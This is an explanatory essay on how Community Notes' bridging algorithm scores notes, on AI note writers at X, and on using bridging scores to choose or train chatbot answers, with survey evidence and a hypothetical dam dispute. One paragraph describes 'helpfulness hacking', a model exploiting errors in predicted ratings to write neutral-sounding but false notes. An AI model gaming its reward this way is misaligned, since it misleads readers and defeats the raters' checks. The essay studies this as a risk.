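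They could be this lenient because the pooled answers still faced several checks. A language model condensed them into a few clear statements, and language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the wording. All the participants then voted on every final statement, and the final count included no predicted votes.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement on every side. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% agreement on every side. Agreement was lowest for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, and highest, at 96%, for recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination.

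These results show that people on three sides of a war could agree on some specific demands, but the participants were self-selected peacebuilders who didn't represent the wider populations. The researchers ran no controlled comparison, so we don't know whether the Community Notes model added anything useful to the group approval rates.

Konya and colleagues warn that scores based only on agreement may favor bland statements over concrete ones. Vagueness seems to be less of a problem, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its support across groups in four Polis datasets. But a clear statement can still be bland if it proposes very little.

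X couldn't hold a complete final vote on millions of notes, but it could hold one on a few important notes by asking a balanced panel to rate each of them. Someone would have to decide what the panel should balance.

### The case for keeping one axis

The best argument for one axis is still that most notes have too few ratings. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical rater judges fewer than 1% of notes, and those notes aren't a random sample, so extra axes could make the note intercepts less reliable. They also cite the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes, but party loyalty may hide other disagreements there.

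The second axis helped predict hidden ratings, but that test counts every rating equally, so notes with hundreds of ratings dominate the result. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a second axis would help or harm a note with ten ratings.

Statuses might also become less stable. If 20 people rate a note, one person switching from Helpful to Not Helpful lowers their camp's approval by 10 percentage points when there are two equal camps, and by 20 when there are four. Many published notes already lose their Helpful status even with one axis.

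One axis is also easier to audit. Outsiders can refit the model and compare a note's intercept and factor with X's published thresholds. With two axes, they would also have to reproduce X's choice of angle, two neutral points and perhaps a set of groups. Writers would find it harder to understand why their notes failed.

These arguments apply mainly to notes with few ratings. X could keep using one axis for those notes and check a second axis only when enough people from both ends of it have rated a note. Its topic models already work in a similar way.

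### Changing raters' influence instead

Two proposals from 2026 keep the single axis and change how much each rater counts. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, ρ_u, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to a note's quality:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u·f_n

In X's model, ρ_u is 1 for everyone. In the paper's model, a rater gets a ρ_u near 0 and hardly affects the note intercept if their ratings are unrelated to it after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings on heavily rated notes to match the accuracy of X's basic model. Accuracy here means how well early estimates agree with later ones, because the study had no independent measure of true quality.

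Alimohammadi and colleagues first fit the one-axis model and calculate how far each rating is from the model's prediction. They then give more weight to raters for whom this error varies little. They want to stop rewarding people for agreeing with the final verdict, since a person can disagree with it often and still be predictable. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm did.

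The two teams disagree about whether predictability is a good sign. Goyal and colleagues object that a partisan who always votes the party line is highly predictable but may pay no attention to quality.

Neither method fully protects people who dissent along a missing axis. In the earlier pool, 95% of each political camp shared one view on a disputed subject. The one-axis model predicts a rating of 0.95 for a note giving the majority's side and 0.05 for a note giving the minority's. Majority raters' ratings differ from these predictions by 0.05, and minority raters' ratings differ by 0.95. Alimohammadi and colleagues' method would treat the minority raters as erratic, even though their ratings are completely consistent. Goyal and colleagues' method would probably also reduce their influence, because they rate the high-intercept note low and the low-intercept note high.

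A second axis could represent that dissent as a viewpoint if the subject had enough ratings to support it. The two kinds of change are compatible. Goyal and colleagues repeated their main tests with two axes, and their model still did better than the version that gives all raters equal influence. If their model also needs fewer ratings on ordinary notes, that could offset some of the extra ratings a second axis requires.

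## Using bridging scores to decide what a language model says

People put contested claims to chatbots as well as reading about them on X. A chatbot's developer has to decide how the language model behind it should answer, and some researchers propose borrowing the method of Community Notes. For a chatbot, the method would have three steps:

1. People with different views rate the model's answers to questions about contested claims.
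2. A bridging model fits these ratings and gives each answer an intercept, as it does for notes.
3. The developer uses the intercept to pick the best of several drafts, or as a reward in training, so that the model learns to write answers that score well.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) described how to use bridging scores to train a language model to write notes. They called the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. The researchers hope the approach could also help with "pluralistic AI alignment", or building AI systems that respect the values of many different people.

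Developers already train models on human ratings, often by asking a small group of hired labelers which of two answers they prefer. The answer that more labelers choose wins. Bridging would instead reward answers that people on both sides of a divide approve of.

### AI note writers on X

X already uses much of this procedure for notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an open-source program from SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and builds the Grok language models. In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the published ones.

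The program first predicts which user-flagged posts could get a published note. Two versions of Grok then draft up to three notes each. One scoring model picks the best draft from each version, and others reject drafts that seem unlikely to be published. One version, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data to learn what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe this training only in general terms, so it may differ from the method Li and colleagues proposed.

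Once a note has at least three ratings, the program checks every minute whether to delete it. It counts the ratings separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative positions on the viewpoint axis, and deletes notes that will probably fail. Partly for this reason, the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings that month.

Other evidence on AI writers is mostly favorable. Purnell found that X published 88.8% of AI notes that received a verdict, compared with 68.5% of human ones. Among all notes about politics, including those without a verdict, X published 15.8% of those by AI writers and 5.7% of those by people. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. Columbia Journalism Review, however, reported that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, and that quality varied by developer.

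These comparisons partly reflect which posts each writer chose. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On X's scale from 0 to 1, raters on the left and in the center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher.

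X still published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later. The median AI note had 22 ratings, and the median human note had 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

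Language models can therefore write notes that appeal to raters at both ends of the viewpoint axis. The study provides little evidence about disagreements that the axis misses, because it grouped raters only by their position on that axis.

### From notes to chatbot answers

In *Supernotes*, an earlier project, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used predicted ratings to choose between drafts. A language model combined several unpublished notes on a post into 100 new candidates. A second model, trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate. The researchers put the predicted ratings through X's algorithm and kept the candidate with the highest intercept, provided it passed checks for neutral language and valid links.

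They tested the result on 100 posts with 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants preferred the new note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on chatbot answers. They chose 20 American political issues, such as abortion and gun control, and wrote ten questions on each, based on real Reddit posts. Five language models answered every question in their usual way. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph. The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer per issue.

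Here are the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| GPT answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer scored less than a tenth of a point lower with each side than an answer written for that side. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on a good answer to a question about it.

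Stray and colleagues compared approval from two known sides instead of using the Community Notes model, and they let the sides differ from issue to issue. This mattered even in the United States, where opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide.

Most other work on political bias in chatbots assumes a single left-right axis. According to Stray and colleagues, the tests that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have described measure only liberal or conservative slant. Newer training methods use the same axis. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers from −3 for liberal to +3 for conservative, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains on left-right pairs.

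No AI lab appears to have reported training a general chatbot on bridging scores. X's rules forbid developers from training a foundation or frontier model on its content, so SpaceXAI's competitors would probably have to collect their own ratings.

### A chatbot has to give some answer

X usually leaves a post without a note, but a chatbot replies to every question, even if only to refuse.

The Community Writer succeeds partly because it can submit notes on only a small share of the posts it sees, whereas a chatbot can't choose its questions in this way. In June 2026 its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The program drafted notes for 76,787 of them, submitted notes on 8,981 and had notes published on 946. Many of the other posts probably needed no correction, but the program also held back its drafts on about 88% of the posts it had written for. X rewards this caution by allowing an AI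 writer with a 10% success rate to submit 50 notes a day and one with a 20% success rate to submit 500.

Small differences in score also matter more for a chatbot because it has to answer. In the earlier example, one note had 80% approval in one camp and 10% in the other, and the second had 60% in both. X would publish neither, so their order wouldn't matter. If they were a chatbot's only two drafts, the ranking would decide which one the user reads. The 60% draft ranks higher when the neutral point is midway between the camps. But the neutral point tends to drift toward the average rater, and if it moved past 0.43 on that example's scale, the partisan draft would rank higher.

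A developer could set a minimum score and have the chatbot decline to answer when no draft reached it. The balanced answers did well with both sides, but their average approval of 0.68 and 0.69 corresponds to an intercept of about 0.19 in the simplified arithmetic used earlier, less than half of the 0.40 that X requires. This comparison is rough because the two rating scales differ, but it suggests that a chatbot using X's threshold would decline to answer most of the time.

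### Predicted ratings inherit the axis

Published notes have usually collected dozens of ratings, but a chatbot writes a new answer to almost every question, and nobody has rated that answer. Even in the study by Stray and colleagues, only about 19 people rated each of the 1,600 answers, or fewer than ten per side on average.

People's willingness to give feedback is already limited. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. These notes were published less often than notes written by people alone or by AI programs alone, and a major reason was that too few people took part.

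A developer would have to predict most ratings, as the Supernotes researchers did. Their model used the text of the post and the note, but the only information it had about each rater was leniency and position on the viewpoint axis, so it must predict the same rating of a given note for any two raters who match on both.

Suppose half the raters trust health agencies, and this trust is unrelated to politics or leniency. All the raters who trust the agencies approve of an answer about vaccines, and all the others reject it. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it gives every rater a 50% chance of approving. The simulated jury produces about the right number of approvals, and the answer gets an intercept of 0, as it would with real ratings.

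However, the simulation assigns approvals and rejections to jurors at random. With real ratings on many such answers, a researcher could fit a second axis and find the two groups. Adding an axis to the simulated ratings would not help, because those ratings contain no information about the groups.

Training on such predictions could also teach a model to ignore small groups. Suppose it drafts two answers to a question about a religious custom. The first has 88% approval in every group. The second has the approval of everyone except a religious minority, which makes up 5% of raters and is spread evenly across left and right. The first gets an intercept of 0.38 and the second gets 0.45, so training rewards the answer that the whole minority rejects. Such cases arise by chance among human-written notes, but training would push the model toward them.

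Li and colleagues suggest predicting the ratings of different types of users, so a developer could also describe raters by country, religion or trust in institutions. The prediction model would then need real ratings from each group, and someone would have to choose the groups.

Predictions also become less reliable when a model learns to exploit their errors. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. They also expect a model that only maximizes the predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding novelty as well, although this would not make the notes more accurate.

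The Supernotes study tested only notes with a predicted intercept above 0.40, but the average intercept from participants' ratings was 0.32. Part of the gap may come from the penalties in X's algorithm, because each note had only about five ratings. The simulated jury identified the best-rated note about three-quarters of the time when a post had two or three notes, but only about half the time when it had more. Training a language model would involve comparing many more drafts than these posts had notes.

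AI writers could also gradually make some disagreements harder for the algorithm to detect. Because they are trained to avoid arguments, they skip or delete notes that are likely to divide raters, so X collects fewer ratings on those disagreements. The viewpoint axis depends on how many ratings each disagreement gets. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is happening.

### One answer for many countries

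A chatbot used worldwide often gives nearly the same answer in every country. A developer could score that answer on a single axis only if people in different countries disagreed along similar lines, or at least had rated enough of the same answers to be compared.

Survey evidence from around the world suggests that people often don't disagree along similar lines. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* combines 1,299 questions from nine international survey programs and 23 national election studies. It places 1.14 million people on four scales, which measure social liberalism, economic left-right views, commitment to democracy and hostility to elites.

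A single left-right axis is enough only if people's social views help predict their economic views. In the United States they do, with a correlation of 0.70, but the median correlation across 83 countries is −0.015. In Austria the correlation is −0.47, so socially conservative Austrians tend to be on the economic left.

The researchers also ranked countries by how divided they are on each scale. Of the 81 countries with data on all four scales, 39 had their highest rank on democracy or elites, divisions that a left-right axis would miss. Iraq is more divided than only about 15% of countries on social and economic questions, but more divided than 79% on democracy and 93% on elites.

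Volunteer raters probably follow politics more closely than most people, so their social and economic views might be more strongly correlated. In 11 of the 74 countries with suitable data, this correlation rose with political interest, from 0.12 among the least interested third of people to 0.36 among the most interested third. In the other 63, it stayed near zero at every level of interest.

The study also shows how hard it is to compare people who have answered different questions. Only 134 of the 1,299 questions appear in more than one survey program, and all comparisons between programs depend on them. Estimates for the same country sometimes differed by as much as 0.7 standard deviations between two programs. Comparisons between countries are especially uncertain for social liberalism, because its questions seem to work differently in different regions. Chatbot users in two countries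 would also have rated few of the same answers, unless a developer deliberately asked them to.

These surveys measure general attitudes, and people may divide differently when they judge a factual answer. In the study, between 58% and 88% of the variation in attitudes is within countries, so a bridging method that handled each country's internal divisions well would cover much of the world's disagreement.

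The drafts may also be too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and, for each, chose among four answers that reflected different values. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all favored secular values and self-expression and matched the preferences of only 41% of the people.

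Asking a model for several drafts didn't help much. Only 15% of sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values in a single prompt raised the figure to 60%. Choosing the draft with the highest bridging score can't produce an answer that appeals to religious users if none of the drafts would.

Zhang and colleagues used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset in which 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. This makes it one of the best available resources for studying how preferences differ, but it isn't enough to settle how to score contested claims. Stray and colleagues point out that it has no political prompts. Participants also picked their favorite of four answers, so the data don't show whether they would have accepted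 the other three. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, but ten is too few to estimate approval separately on several sides.

### A dispute over a dam

A hypothetical case shows how these problems combine. An upstream country has built a dam on a river, and the downstream country blames the dam for a water shortage. The upstream government blames drought. Measurements show that drought caused about two-thirds of the fall in the river's flow and the dam caused the rest. In each country, people on the left and the right mostly accept their own government's account.

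A chatbot developer has 80 raters from the upstream country and 20 from the downstream one. In both countries, half the raters are at each end of the main axis because of unrelated domestic arguments. They rate four possible answers to the question of what caused the shortage:

| Answer | Upstream approval | Downstream approval | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought caused it | 95% | 5% | 0.27 |
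| The dam caused it | 5% | 95% | −0.27 |
| The governments disagree, and here is what each says | 65% | 65% | 0.15 |
| Mostly drought, partly the dam, with the measurements | 55% | 40% | 0.02 |

As in the earlier border dispute, the country with more raters wins, although 95% of downstream raters reject its answer. The accurate answer comes third and would still come third if 80 of the raters had come from the downstream country.

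X would publish none of these answers as notes, because none has an intercept of at least 0.40, but the chatbot has to choose one. It would make the same choice if its rating predictor used only each rater's leniency and axis position, because neither indicates the rater's country.

### Scores by country or by claim

The developer could fit a separate model for each country, like X's group models, but this would make the results for the dam dispute worse. "Drought caused it" would get an intercept of 0.45 upstream and "The dam caused it" would get 0.45 downstream, so both answers would pass even X's threshold. The chatbot would then tell people in each country that their own government was right.

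Requiring approval in both countries works better. If each answer's score is the lower of its approval rates in the two countries, the answer that describes the disagreement wins with 65%. But the developer would need to know which countries are involved and recruit enough raters in each. With five raters from each end of the main axis in each country, two countries require at least 20 ratings per answer, and 13 countries require 130. Requiring approval from more countries also lets more groups block an accurate answer, as with the publication rules for several axes.

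Stray and colleagues asked participants where they stood on each issue and compared approval on the two sides, which avoids having to sort people by country. In the dam example, the developer could ask people whether the dam was the main cause of the shortage. Most would answer in line with their government, but those who disagreed with it would be counted on the other side. The developer would not have to infer an axis or a neutral point from ratings.

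This is the most direct way to deal with a disagreement that the main axis misses, but someone must notice the dispute, find a question that captures it and recruit people on both sides. A developer could do that for a few hundred common questions, but not for every claim users might ask about.

### Answers that describe the disagreement

Describing both sides is a natural fallback when no draft wins broad approval. The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study did this, and on 60% of the issues they came closer than any other kind of answer to the ideal of high and equal approval from both sides. They did less well on some subjects, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one written from their side.

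The 20 issues were about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and the researchers deliberately left out purely factual disputes. Giving both sides equal space on a factual question can mislead. In the dam example, the third answer gives each government's claims but omits the measurements that would help a reader judge between them. One participant in the study made a similar complaint about an answer on school vouchers, insisting that there were not two sides.

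### Evidence standards

A developer could instead set rules for evidence that don't depend on whether raters agree. The rules might require an answer to include relevant measurements, cite only sources that support its claims, and acknowledge uncertainty.

The Community Writer already applies a rule of this kind, which doesn't depend on raters' opinions. When a post contains a picture or video, a language model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources cited in the draft note. If the note claims that a picture is out of context, one of its sources must show the same picture in its original context.

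Such rules have their own difficulty, because people also disagree about which sources to trust. If Andreou and Sirivianos are right about what their second axis means, X's algorithm misses this disagreement. Strict standards also might not make a model seem neutral. MIT News reported in 2024 that reward models, which score answers during training, leaned left even when researchers had trained them on factual statements. The lean alone doesn't show whether the training was flawed or the evidence favors one side on some of the issues.

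The most promising approach is probably to check the evidence first and then use bridging to choose among the answers that pass. For the dam, the evidence check would exclude the first two answers, because each leaves out a known cause. It would also exclude the third if the rules required measurements. The developer could then draft several versions of the fourth answer and pick the one with the highest approval in the country that likes it less. A version that gave the measurements and then each government's response might get more than the 40% approval in the table.

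This approach asks raters to judge whether an answer is clear, fair and respectful, which they can do well. Few of them can work out how much water a dam holds back. The developer would still have to publish and defend its evidence rules, and some users would reject them.

### The best defense of bridging, and why agreement is not truth

The strongest defense of bridging is that the usual alternatives are worse. If a developer chooses a chatbot's answers by majority preference among labelers, a large group can outvote a small one on every question. A bridging model with one axis prevents this for at least one major disagreement. Current methods also produce answers with a visible political lean. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers.

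Stray and colleagues also argue that a society is better off with some sources of information that people on all sides trust than with a separate source for each camp. Li and colleagues expect personal AI assistants to adapt more and more to what each user already believes, and see bridging as a way to preserve some common ground.

But agreement can't establish whether a claim is true. In the dam example, people on the left and right in the upstream country sincerely agree on an answer that is partly false. Agreement between opponents is good evidence when they have different reasons to be skeptical and can check the facts for themselves, but weak evidence when they share a national loyalty, rely on the same news reports or are persuaded by the same fluent explanation.

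Such mistakes may also do more harm in a chatbot than in a note. A note appears beneath the post it disputes, so readers can compare the two, whereas a chatbot's answer often appears alone. Li and colleagues warn that better language models may be able to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They suggest, among other things, having one AI system criticize a note and another defend it before people rate it. This could help raters notice a distorted source or a missing fact, such as the dam's share of the shortage, but the upstream country would still have four times as many raters.
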